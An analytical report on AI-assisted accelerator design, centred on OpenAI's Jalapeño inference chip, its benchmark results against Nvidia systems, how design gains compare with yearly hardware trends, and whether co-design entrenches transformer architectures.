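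OpenAI says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work at the intended speed, but there is no Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison, so the area savings remain estimates. If the vector and matrix units together took up half of the compute die, the savings would be roughly 5% or 6% of the die's area. That would still be far more than the saving from Nvidia's PrefixRL circuits, probably well under 1% of an H100, because OpenAI's models worked on units that the chip repeats many times.

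OpenAI compared the new circuits with its engineers' earlier versions, some of which the engineers would have improved anyway, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans weeks*, experts had expected many of the models' ideas, but about twenty would have taken people another month to find.

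OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. GPT-4o was far weaker than the models available by the end of 2026, so the savings are poor evidence of what a current model could do with the same circuits.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip. The headline summary of its June announcement incorrectly says "from design to production". Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most output late in the year.

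The length of the project depends on when the count starts.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Time to tape-out in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | mid-2024 | 16 months |
| Architecture concept | late 2024 | about a year |
| First RTL | early 2025 | 9 months |

The 16-month figure comes from Shan and colleagues. The other two starting points come from ServeTheHome's report of the Hot Chips talk, in which the nine months run from the first RTL. That reading fits the other dates best, because if "initial design" included the architecture, the nine months would have to begin in late 2024 and end well before November.

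Counting from the architecture concept, Jalapeño took about a year, while Tesla's self-driving chip took 14 months from architecture to tape-out. Jalapeño's time is fast for a chip of its size on a 3-nanometre process, but it is not drastically shorter than Tesla's.

AI is one of several possible explanations for Jalapeño's short design schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says that designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months, and notes that Broadcom reuses a lot of logic across customers' chips. Any reuse in Jalapeño was probably in its connections to other chips, given Broadcom's part in the project. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

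According to All About Circuits, Brockman told CNBC that the company was surprised by how much the models shortened the schedule. The only figure given for the time saved is the month of work on circuit optimisations, which excludes any time the models saved in verification. Saving a month would be useful on a nine-month schedule, but it would not explain most of the difference from 18 or 24 months.

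### Programming the chip

The evidence that AI helped is stronger for the work after tape-out, when engineers could time each kernel on the chip. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of gpt-oss, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI says this speedup does not apply to the whole model. If the blocks took 60% of the running time, for example, making them 1.65 times as fast would make the model about 1.3 times as fast.

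The expert kernels were also new. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had been testing the silicon for only about three months by the time of the talk, so its experts had not spent years tuning the kernels, as engineers have with popular GPU kernels. The result shows that AI got good performance from an unfamiliar chip faster than experts did, but it is weaker evidence that AI could beat experts on a familiar one.

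Writing the kernels is laborious because they resemble assembly code and some run to about 3,000 lines. OpenAI's engineers write them in Gluon, the company's own language, which lets them specify exactly which part of the hardware holds each number. Automated checks test for wrong results, and a simulator called chilisim predicts performance to within 5% of the real chip's. Tests like these suit an AI agent well because it can try many versions and quickly find out which ones work.

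People were closely involved at first but helped less with later models. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek R1's compressed form of attention until it prepared that model for a benchmark, and Codex wrote them without OpenAI's kernel engineers intervening. Within two months, the team used Codex with GPT-Astra to get good performance from three open-weight models that were not in the chip's original plan. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some response speeds in under two weeks. In eight days, the team went from dividing a model among 8 chips to dividing it among 32.

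### The first results

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems by running those three models on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. The last two columns list Jalapeño's time first.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak throughput per watt, Nvidia = 1 | Shortest response time | Shortest time between tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.03 s, 1.80 s | 0.69 ms, 1.87 ms |
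| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 1.65 s, 5.99 s | 1.43 ms, 5.90 ms |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 1.56 s, 5.31 s | 1.44 ms, 5.48 ms |

The numbers come from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems matched those on Nvidia chips, but they did not run the full suite themselves.

"Per watt" here means per watt of rated chip power, which is 700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for the GB200 and 1,400 W for the GB300. Multiplying by these ratings gives the throughput per chip. One Jalapeño reached about 83% of a GB300's peak on DeepSeek R1 and about 77% on Kimi K2.5. It was about 11% ahead of the GB200 on gpt-oss. Jalapeño's lead at peak is therefore mainly in efficiency, which OpenAI wants because its data centres are short of power.

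Rated power is a rough measure of power use. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 W for long in these tests, so using its rated power may understate its efficiency. But rated power leaves out the host processors, switches and power supplies that chips need. Shan and colleagues estimated the power of a Jalapeño rack and its host rack at roughly 160 kW for 128 chips, or 1,250 W per chip. They also compared throughput per megawatt for whole installations, and Jalapeño still led the Blackwell systems.

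The workload was easy in one respect, because each test request was a single turn, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. An agent may take hundreds of turns over a growing text, and its speed then depends on how well the system stores, finds and reuses old key-value caches. Shan and colleagues have a benchmark for this, AgentX, but had seen no Jalapeño results on it.

The tests also left out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Nvidia's systems already support this. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 with speculative decoding on the GB300 but without it on Jalapeño, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per watt shrank from 1.7 to 1.5 times. The lead would presumably grow again once Jalapeño supports the technique too.

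OpenAI's largest figures, between 54 and 104 times the throughput, come from comparing the systems at the fastest token rate the Nvidia hardware could reach. At that rate, the Nvidia hardware can serve very few users at once (only one for gpt-oss), so its throughput is very low. The figures are useful to anyone selling very fast responses, but they don't describe ordinary serving.

None of this measures how much AI contributed to the chip. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer memory than Blackwell's, and Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño has the most memory bandwidth per watt of the accelerators they compared. Decode is mostly memory-bound, so it would benefit from that bandwidth no matter how the adders were designed. Nvidia's Rubin generation also uses HBM4, so it is a closer match to Jalapeño than Blackwell is.

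### Other developers

Google and Google DeepMind designed the eighth generation of TPUs as two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. OpenAI also uses separate hardware for training, though its chip handles both phases of inference. The people who build Google's models can tell its chip designers what they need, as OpenAI's researchers did. AI has a narrower documented role in TPU design, mainly AlphaEvolve's work on circuits.

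Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. It confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to build up its own chip-design team, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, and it plans to train Claude on chip-design tasks. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own accelerators. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft's and Meta's programmes have struggled to get going despite running for much longer than OpenAI's, which suggests that a large budget and in-house AI expertise don't guarantee quick results.

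Nvidia has used learned systems in chip design for years, including PrefixRL. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports a conversation between its chief scientist, Bill Dally, and Google's Jeff Dean at an Nvidia conference. Dally described a reinforcement-learning system that lays out a chip's building blocks and language models trained on decades of proprietary material. He would like to tell a model to design a new GPU and leave it to work for a couple of days, but said that Nvidia is still a long way from that.

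AMD has let OpenAI's models work on its designs, which is a harder test than Jalapeño because AMD's engineers had already optimised the blocks heavily. The models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU and used chip-design software from Synopsys to check that each block still did the same thing. The rewrites improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. In a block of AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%. These gains apply to individual blocks, not whole chips. OpenAI says that the GPU work took under five months, compared with about a year normally. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip design that it recently sent for manufacture, which is good evidence that its engineers trust them.

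In all these accounts, people choose the architecture and AI improves the parts. None mentions an automated search that set the array sizes, memories or links of a production accelerator, even though Google's researchers have published several such methods, including FAST and PRIME. The companies may well run such searches and keep the results to themselves so that competitors can't copy a good design process.

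OpenAI has tested whether its models can design a complete but very small processor. It used two open 32-bit cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and scored 9,881 runs by several models. In one task, the model had to make an existing core faster. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both cores, and on PicoRV32 its average score was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra with a similar number of tokens. In the other task, the model wrote a core from a written specification. All five models scored higher on this task, where they could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions. OpenAI says future tests need stricter requirements, a limit on area, and timing checks after physical synthesis. It is also working with Synopsys on a model, GPT-Synopsys, that is meant to use chip-design tools as an experienced engineer would.

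## How the gains compare with a new chip generation

In simulation, FAST's best chip for several networks had 2.4 times the performance per watt of a TPU v3. Accelerators improve every year without published search methods, so a gain like this is easier to judge as the number of years ordinary progress would take to match it.

### The yearly trend

The research group Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, this measure rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older chips. Because the three-year trend includes this one large step, it is only a rough guide to the next three years.

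Performance per watt has been tracked for longer. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that it doubles every two years, and in 2026 Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still reported growth of roughly 40% a year.

Delivered performance can grow faster than these specifications do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better memory, networks and software probably account for much of the difference.

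### Steps between generations

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) compares Google's new chips with Ironwood, the previous generation. Google reports up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar for the TPU 8t, up to 1.8 times the inference performance per dollar for the TPU 8i, and up to twice the performance per watt for both.

Google changed several things at once in its eighth-generation TPUs. The TPU 8t has twice the bandwidth between chips and adds 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles the throughput of its matrix units. The TPU 8i has three times as much on-chip memory and a new network that cuts the longest route among 1,024 chips from 16 hops to 7. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the on-chip memory to fit the key-value caches of reasoning models. That is co-design, but Google doesn't say whether an automated search had any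 part in it.

For Nvidia's step from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, report 5.4 times the throughput per megawatt. Their introduction gives this as the gain over the GB200, but their detailed comparison ties it to the newer GB300, at a speed the GB200 can't reach. The multiple depends heavily on the conditions:

| Blackwell baseline | Workload | Rubin's throughput per megawatt, baseline = 1 |
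| --- | --- | --- |
| GB300, July 2026 software | DeepSeek R1, up to 100 tokens a second per user | about 2 |
| GB300, July 2026 software | DeepSeek R1, about 200 tokens a second | about 4 |
| GB300, July 2026 software | DeepSeek R1, 300 tokens a second | 5.4 |
| GB200, 2025 software | DeepSeek R1, 150 tokens a second | about 10 |
| GB300 | recorded sessions of coding agents | up to 30 |

All the Rubin figures come from vendors. The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues did not verify its results. The last row is from NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. The ratio there is inflated because the GB300 can serve very few users at 300 tokens a second. Ibarra and colleagues' figures imply that even the fast modes of frontier models run at about 100 tokens a second, so a factor of 2 is probably the best guide to ordinary use. At such speeds,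 the gain per dollar over the GB200 is a factor of about 1.5, because a Rubin chip costs nearly twice as much per hour to own and run.

Rubin also has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's chips and faster communication between GPUs. Its matrix circuits have twice the 4-bit and 8-bit throughput of those in the earlier Blackwell chips used in the GB200.

### Where past gains came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), breaks down the company's progress from the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, which can do 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which can do 20,000 trillion.

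| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The products match the rise in peak speed, which was 1,015-fold and 5,076-fold.

Smaller formats help so much because halving the bits cuts a multiplier's work to about a quarter. Complex instructions help by spreading a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. According to Dally's talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules, while one multiply-add uses 1.5. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the total is about 16 picojoules per operation. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules to do 128 operations, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead,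 or about 1.1 picojoules per operation.

The speedup from sparsity is mainly theoretical. The hardware runs twice as fast if two of every four weights are zero, but Ibarra and colleagues say nobody used this feature, because it required pruning and retraining the model.

Dally reports a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over 12 years, or 81% a year, which is twice Epoch AI's rate. The choice of number formats probably explains most of the gap. If, among format changes, we count only the step from 32 to 16 bits, which Dally credits with a 4-fold gain, and leave out sparsity, the rate falls to 44%. Epoch AI similarly found that raw operations per second rose by only about 20% a year before adding the gains from matrix circuits and smaller formats.

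Number formats and instructions together supplied a factor of 400 in Nvidia's gains. FAST's search includes neither, since it leaves out quantization and chooses among sizes and arrangements of existing kinds of unit. Nvidia's largest gains came from engineers adding new options, so they are weak evidence of how much a search through existing options can find.

### Diminishing returns

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, argue that gains of this kind will run out, because specialisation makes better use of a given number of transistors, and once that number stops growing, designers have less and less room for improvement. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, uses Bitcoin mining as an example. Miners compute one fixed function, and their chips changed little after a few one-time optimisations. Graphics chips gain from adding parallel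 units, but that requires more transistors.

Later chips partly support this. Instruction overhead was 16% of arithmetic energy with Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instruction and is about 11% today, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy. The B200's last factor of 2 came from using twice as much silicon. Number formats also can't shrink much further. Rubin can store weights as 3-bit indices into a small table, which takes 3.125 bits per weight compared with 4.25 for MXFP4, but it still multiplies the weights as 8-bit numbers.

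But the overall trend has not slowed. Neural networks differ from Bitcoin mining because researchers can change the calculation, for instance by keeping a model accurate with 4-bit weights. Chips have also gained from better memory and links, which don't depend on the number of transistors on the compute die. Dally expects another tenfold gain from sparsity, number formats and data movement. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument holds for several individual sources of improvement, but not yet for accelerators as a whole.

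### Converting a gain into years

If performance per watt grows by a fraction r each year, a one-time gain g is worth:

years of trend = ln(g) / ln(1 + r)

With r = 0.40, a gain of 2.4 is worth 0.875 / 0.336 = 2.6 years.

| Gain in performance per watt | Factor | Years of trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAST, a chip for each network | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| FAST, one chip for five networks | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| FAST's mappings and fusion on a TPU v3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
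| TPU 8t or 8i over Ironwood | up to 2 | up to 2.1 |
| Rubin over GB300, up to 100 tokens a second | about 2 | about 2.1 |

FAST's shared chip is thus worth slightly more than one recent generation. But better software on the old hardware could account for 1.6 years of its 2.6-year gain, leaving about one year for the new chip design. This split is approximate because the averages cover different sets of networks and some of the new mappings might need hardware changes.

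The conversion also slightly understates FAST's gain, because Zhang and colleagues compared chips on the same manufacturing process, while the trend includes process improvements. The threefold gain that Dally attributes to process over 12 years is about 10% a year. Without it, the trend would be about 28% a year, and a factor of 2.4 would equal 3.6 years of progress.

Zhang and colleagues assume that performance per dollar would rise by the same factor of 2.4. If so, the gain would equal 2.2 years of progress at Epoch's central rate, or between 1.7 and 2.8 years across the confidence interval.

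### From a smaller circuit to a better chip

A gain in one circuit has to be scaled by the circuit's share of the chip. Suppose an AI system makes a matrix unit 10% smaller, about what OpenAI reports for Jalapeño, and assume that matrix units fill 30% of the die:

saving = 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of the die

The factory then gets about 3% more chips from each wafer. Even if the whole price of an accelerator fell by 3%, the gain in performance per dollar would equal only about four weeks of the trend. The real saving is smaller, because buyers also pay for HBM, packaging and links.

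Designers could instead keep the die the same size and fill the freed space with more matrix units. The 30% of the die that matrix units originally took up would then hold 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many. An 11% rise in peak speed equals about three months of chip progress. But the chip would need enough power for the extra units, and they would speed up only compute-bound work such as prefill, not decode, which is limited by memory.

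### Why published multiples are too high

Many papers compare a new design with an old chip, such as the TPU v3 from 2018. Rivals also keep improving while engineers turn the design into a product. If a design is 2.4 times as efficient as today's chips but takes two years to reach data centres, ordinary progress will have made other chips 1.96 times as efficient by then. The new design will be only 1.22 times as efficient as those chips, a lead of about seven months of progress. Jalapeño's results also depend on which chip it is compared with. By Shan and colleagues' estimates, it still beats Rubin's July figures per megawatt, but the two are about equal per dollar.

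Baselines also tend to get less tuning than the new method. The tenfold gain for Rubin in the table above relies on a comparison with a GB200 running year-old software. Comparisons of search algorithms have the same problem. In the ArchGym experiments, a carefully tuned genetic algorithm beat a more specialised one.

Designing a chip for a single workload also raises the multiple, though by less than FAST's headline figures suggest. On the same five networks, chips specialised for each network averaged 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the shared chip. The difference equals about half a year of improvement at the trend rate.

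Most of the designs have only been simulated, and a search tends to favour designs that the simulator overrates. Zhang and colleagues also simulated the baseline, which only partly corrects for this.

Finally, gains at different levels of the stack overlap. Suppose a neural-network layer needs 1 ms of arithmetic and 3 ms of memory transfers, which run at the same time. Storing values in half as many bits makes the layer twice as fast, and so does fusing operations to halve the memory transfers. Doing both cuts the transfers to 0.75 ms, but the arithmetic still takes 1 ms, so the layer becomes 3 times as fast instead of 4.

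FAST's own tests show a much larger overlap between gains. Four separate changes to FAST-Large each cut its efficiency on BERT to between 44% and 77% of the original: removing fusion, and restoring the TPU's sizes for the main on-chip memory, the arrays and the local memories. Multiplying the four implied gains (1/0.44, 1/0.51, 1/0.56 and 1/0.77) as if they were independent gives a factor of 10, but the chip's actual advantage over the rescaled TPU was a factor of 2.4. Combining the gains from separate papers on mapping, quantization and chip design can overstate the total in the same way.

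### Repeating the search

A supporter of automated design could reply that a company can repeat the search for every generation. Suppose search makes each new chip 10% more efficient than engineers alone would have made it, and a generation lasts two years. An annual efficiency improvement of 40% would then become 47%, and after ten years the chips would be 1.6 times as efficient as they would have been without search.

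This requires a new 10% gain each generation. Searching the same template for the same workload will soon find little more, so further gains have to come from new networks, new manufacturing processes or new options in the template. All of these change between generations, so some repeated gain is plausible. But the past trend already includes whatever AI tools have contributed, such as the PrefixRL circuits in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, so adding their full effect to the trend would count part of it twice.

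Search can also save design time. If performance per watt improves 40% a year, reaching the market one month earlier gains 2.8%, about as much as the 3% die saving adds to performance per dollar. Nine months would gain 29%. Saving time may therefore be more valuable, especially since Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years.

Finishing one chip nine months early is a one-time gain. To raise the yearly rate of improvement, a company has to shorten the interval between generations every time, and the new chips have to be better. A faster design process doesn't make the next generation of HBM available sooner or shorten the time a factory needs to build the chips. It does let architects decide later, when they know more about the models the chip will run. Vahdat says Google had to anticipate the demand for inference several years in advance because hardware takes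 much longer to develop than software.

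## Whether co-design entrenches current model architectures

A search fits a chip to the networks its designers put into the workload, and designers usually pick networks that are already popular. Critics worry that this makes popular architectures hard to replace. Their argument describes a loop:

1. Search optimises chips for today's networks.
2. The resulting chips make today's networks cheap to train and run.
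3. Researchers have limited budgets, so they choose architectures that run well on the chips they can get.
4. The next search starts from a workload full of the same architectures.

Hardware search can widen a speed gap between two architectures. Suppose architectures A and B learn equally well from each operation, but A keeps a chip's arithmetic units 50% busy and B only 10%. For the same money, A gets five times as much training, so it will look better in any comparison at equal cost. Suppose A then makes up 99% of the running time in the workload used for the next hardware search. A design change that makes A 2% faster and B half as fast still cuts the total time by about 1%, so the search accepts it. A's speed advantage over B grows from five times to about ten.

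There is good evidence that hardware influences which model architectures researchers pursue. There is much weaker evidence that automated search adds to this influence, or that this influence is causing researchers to miss a much better architecture.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Most of the essay's examples are good ideas that had to wait for the right technology. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s, but nobody could make the parts precisely enough, and the idea returned only with electronics a century later.

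Neural networks also went decades without suitable hardware. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had both backpropagation, the standard training method, and convolutional layers, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices. The main AI programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were better suited to logical rules than to neural networks. Neural networks became popular only after researchers repurposed GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

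These cases are persuasive evidence that hardware can delay ideas, but Hooker picked them with hindsight, and hardware was not the only obstacle. Babbage also ran out of money, and neural networks lacked large datasets.

Hooker expects specialised chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so companies build it for established commercial workloads.

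Barham and Isard (2019) describe a more recent case in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. They were working on capsule networks, image classifiers whose units exchange small vectors or matrices instead of single numbers. None of the hand-tuned kernels for GPUs and TPUs fit the extra dimensions. Tools that generate kernels automatically were unreliable. Even for an ordinary convolution, one generated kernel was still 8 times too slow after an hour of search. The best option they found was to build capsules from standard operations, which moved about 100 times as much data as necessary.

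Better tools can recover some of this loss. In a student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used automatically generated kernels to train a capsule network 2.2 times as fast. Capsule networks never became common, but neither study shows whether slow kernels were the reason.

### Models shaped by GPUs

Developers of language models now say openly that they design around their chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links inside each server (400 GB/s instead of 900) to comply with regulations. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain how the links affected the model. Its 256 experts are spread over eight servers, and each token uses eight experts. Each GPU can send about 160 GB/s within its server but only about 40 GB/s to other servers. If a token's experts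 are on eight different servers, its data must cross the slower links between servers eight times. DeepSeek therefore limits each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduces the maximum to four crossings. The limit changes what the model computes, because a token can't always use the experts that would suit it best.

DeepSeek also dropped LogFMT, a number format that spaces its values evenly on a logarithmic scale. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, its 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than either standard 8-bit floating-point format. But the GPUs had no circuits for it, and converting numbers to and from it could have added 50% to 100% overhead to communication. This is a direct example of the hardware lottery, although little was lost.

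State-space models, an alternative to attention, went through a larger change. Like linear attention, they keep a fixed-size state and update it with every token. In the original Mamba model, different parts of the state can fade at different rates. According to the survey *Visual Mamba* (2024), Mamba-2 replaces these rates with a single number, which lets the chip do most of the computation as matrix products. The designers gave up some generality for speed, and *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) reports that the new core layer is 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's.

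Models also influence chip design. DeepSeek asked for matrix units that can apply a separate scale to each small block of numbers, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But hardware support doesn't guarantee adoption. For example, hardly anyone used Nvidia's support for sparsity.

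Earlier chips also did not prevent the rise of the transformer. *Serving Recurrent Neural Networks Efficiently with a Spatial Accelerator*, a 2019 slide deck by Zhao, Zhang and Olukotun, cites Google's 2017 figures for its workload, which was 61% plain feed-forward networks, 29% recurrent networks and 5% convolutional ones. Transformers appeared the same year and soon displaced recurrent networks in language work. But transformers suited the hardware, because they process all the tokens of a training text together in large matrix products, while traditional recurrent networks must process them one by one. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of attention's success to this parallelism, to efficient kernels and to attention's ability to retrieve earlier text.

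All of this evidence comes from individual cases, and there seems to be no study that measures how well an architecture's fit with current hardware predicts its adoption. It would have to separate fit from quality, which is hard because researchers usually judge quality by training on the same hardware. The closest measurements compare devices. *Rank Portability Does Not Imply Feasibility Portability* (2026) uses data on 10,000 GPT-style networks and 13 devices, as well as an older set of image classifiers. Speed rankings carried over from one device to another much better than the list of networks that met a given limit. The choice of device therefore affects which networks a team can deploy, but the networks compared were all variants within a family.

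The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that the diversity of AI methods has stagnated and that leading companies use a narrower range than universities do. Hardware could be a cause, but the same would happen if transformers were the best option.

### Whether automated search adds to the problem

Automated search is very unlikely to have caused the present concentration on transformers, since no company has said that it used search to choose a production accelerator's architecture. People have specialised chips for transformers without it. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers, and the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists several research designs for them. Specialisation can also exclude some transformers. Shan and colleagues note that the very large systolic arrays in Etched's chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium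 can require large batches or layer dimensions that divide exactly.

Search could still worsen entrenchment in future by removing spare capacity from accelerators. In the Apollo experiments, the best design for the tested networks had less memory than engineers had thought necessary, which leaves less room for a future network that needs more. Searches over networks can also exclude new ideas from the start if, like the one in *MobileLLM-Flash*, they consider only what existing software supports.

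Searching hardware and networks together can, however, avoid part of the loop. Yildirim and colleagues object to tools that optimise a chip for a fixed network, because the network may be wrong for the hardware. A mismatch can also come from the hardware. Zhou and colleagues' joint search could try ordinary convolutions together with the extra local memory that suits them, whereas separate searches may reject both. But a joint search covers only operations already on its list, so it would not have produced attention.

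The best test of how much specialising a chip slows down later networks is in *A Formalism of DNN Accelerator Flexibility*. The researchers simulated a chip that was tuned for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and could use only one mapping style for every layer. They ran each later network on this chip, on a fixed chip tuned for that network, and on a flexible version of the AlexNet chip that could change tile sizes, loop order, parallelism and array shape. The table gives running times relative to the fixed AlexNet chip, which is set to 1.

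| Network | Fixed chip tuned for this network | Flexible chip tuned for AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| MnasNet (images) | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| BERT (language) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| NCF (recommendations) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The fixed AlexNet chip did almost as well on later image classifiers as chips tuned for them, but it took 4 times as long on BERT and 14 times as long on NCF. Over-specialising therefore slows a chip substantially only when the type of network changes. Flexibility made the chip 11.8 times as fast on average and added less than 1% to its area. That average overstates the benefit, because the fixed chip was a very weak baseline. Even on AlexNet, the network it was tuned for, it took nearly 17 times as long as the flexible one. A more informative result is that, on BERT, the flexible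 chip slightly beat a fixed chip designed for it.

A search can also optimise for generality directly. FAST's chip for five networks was only about 14% less efficient than chips specialised for each one, but the search included all five. UNICO selects for chips that tolerate imperfect mappings, which helped on networks outside its search. Both methods protect against new layer shapes more than against new kinds of operation.

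Shorter design cycles would let chips follow changes in models sooner. But Shan and colleagues' production forecast implies that, even with Jalapeño's fast design schedule, most of the chips will be made more than three years after OpenAI began hiring the team. Faster design alone leaves much of that delay in place. FPGAs avoid the delay but sacrifice some speed and efficiency. *Recent Developments in Transformer Inference Deployment on FPGA Platforms* (2026) describes them as attractive while transformer calculations are changing quickly.

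### New models on existing chips

OpenAI added three open-weight models to Jalapeño's original plan, which is some evidence that a chip for language models need not be specialised for a single model. OpenAI says the chip's advantage is larger on its own frontier models and attributes this to their size. Shan and colleagues reject the idea that the chip is specialised for OpenAI's models. They also saw it run the video game *Doom* and a fluid simulation, both programmed by Codex.

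The demonstrations show that the chip is programmable, but not that it would run a new architecture efficiently. The three models are a better test of that. The test is still not hard, because all three are transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The most unfamiliar part was DeepSeek's compressed attention, for which Codex had to write new kernels.

AI-written kernels are a good answer to Barham and Isard's complaint. If an agent can write a fast kernel in days, a researcher with an unusual operation no longer has to wait for specialists to take an interest. OpenAI's experience suggests this is already practical for variants of attention, at least in a company with plenty of computing power available.

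But a kernel can use only the circuits a chip already has. Today's chips concentrate on matrix multiplication, according to a post on SIGARCH's blog. If matrix units supply 95% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, even a perfect kernel for an operation that can't use them reaches only 5% of that peak. Making kernels easier to write therefore reduces the software disadvantage of such operations but not the hardware disadvantage.

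### Whether researchers are missing a better architecture

Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to test, because nobody can see how a neglected idea would have performed with decades of suitable hardware. Some proposed alternatives have little supporting evidence. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that GPU economics made the transformer the default and that AI should combine different structures for different tasks, as the brain does. The argument relies largely on brain anatomy, and Seol grants that structure does not fully determine what a brain region computes. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that co-design could favour transformers over text diffusion, which refines many tokens at once. The example is odd because text diffusion models usually consist of transformer layers too, and current chips are well suited to processing many tokens together.

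A stronger case is SLIDE, a training method that uses hash tables to skip most of a network's multiplications. *Compute Governance: The Role of Commodity Hardware* reports that SLIDE trained 3.5 times as fast on a 44-core processor as standard training did on Nvidia's V100 GPU, and that later work raised this to as much as 7 times. An algorithm suited to different hardware can evidently be faster on some tasks, but SLIDE has not displaced GPUs for training large language models.

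The most useful evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, who revived a type of network that fits GPUs badly. Non-linear recurrent networks can track changing facts, such as the positions of pieces in a chess game, in ways that transformers provably can't without writing out intermediate steps. But each update needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU can't process a text's tokens in parallel. These networks had also been worse at predicting text. Mishra and colleagues argue that the cause was the small size of their memory and not the non-linearity. They replaced the usual list of numbers with a matrix H, updated as follows:

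new H = f × H + (1 − f) × tanh(HW + kvᵀ)

Here f controls how much of the old state remains, W is a learned matrix, and k and v come from the current token. With a 64-by-16 state, the product HW fits the GPU's matrix units without padding at any batch size.

In models with 410 million weights and no attention, the new layer did about as well as Mamba-2 and much better than older non-linear networks. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights and some attention layers, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than with Gated DeltaNet, a leading form of linear attention. Replacing only one of the Gated DeltaNet layers gave similar accuracy gains and kept training speed within 6% of the original. It also raised scores on a long-text test by up to 8 points.

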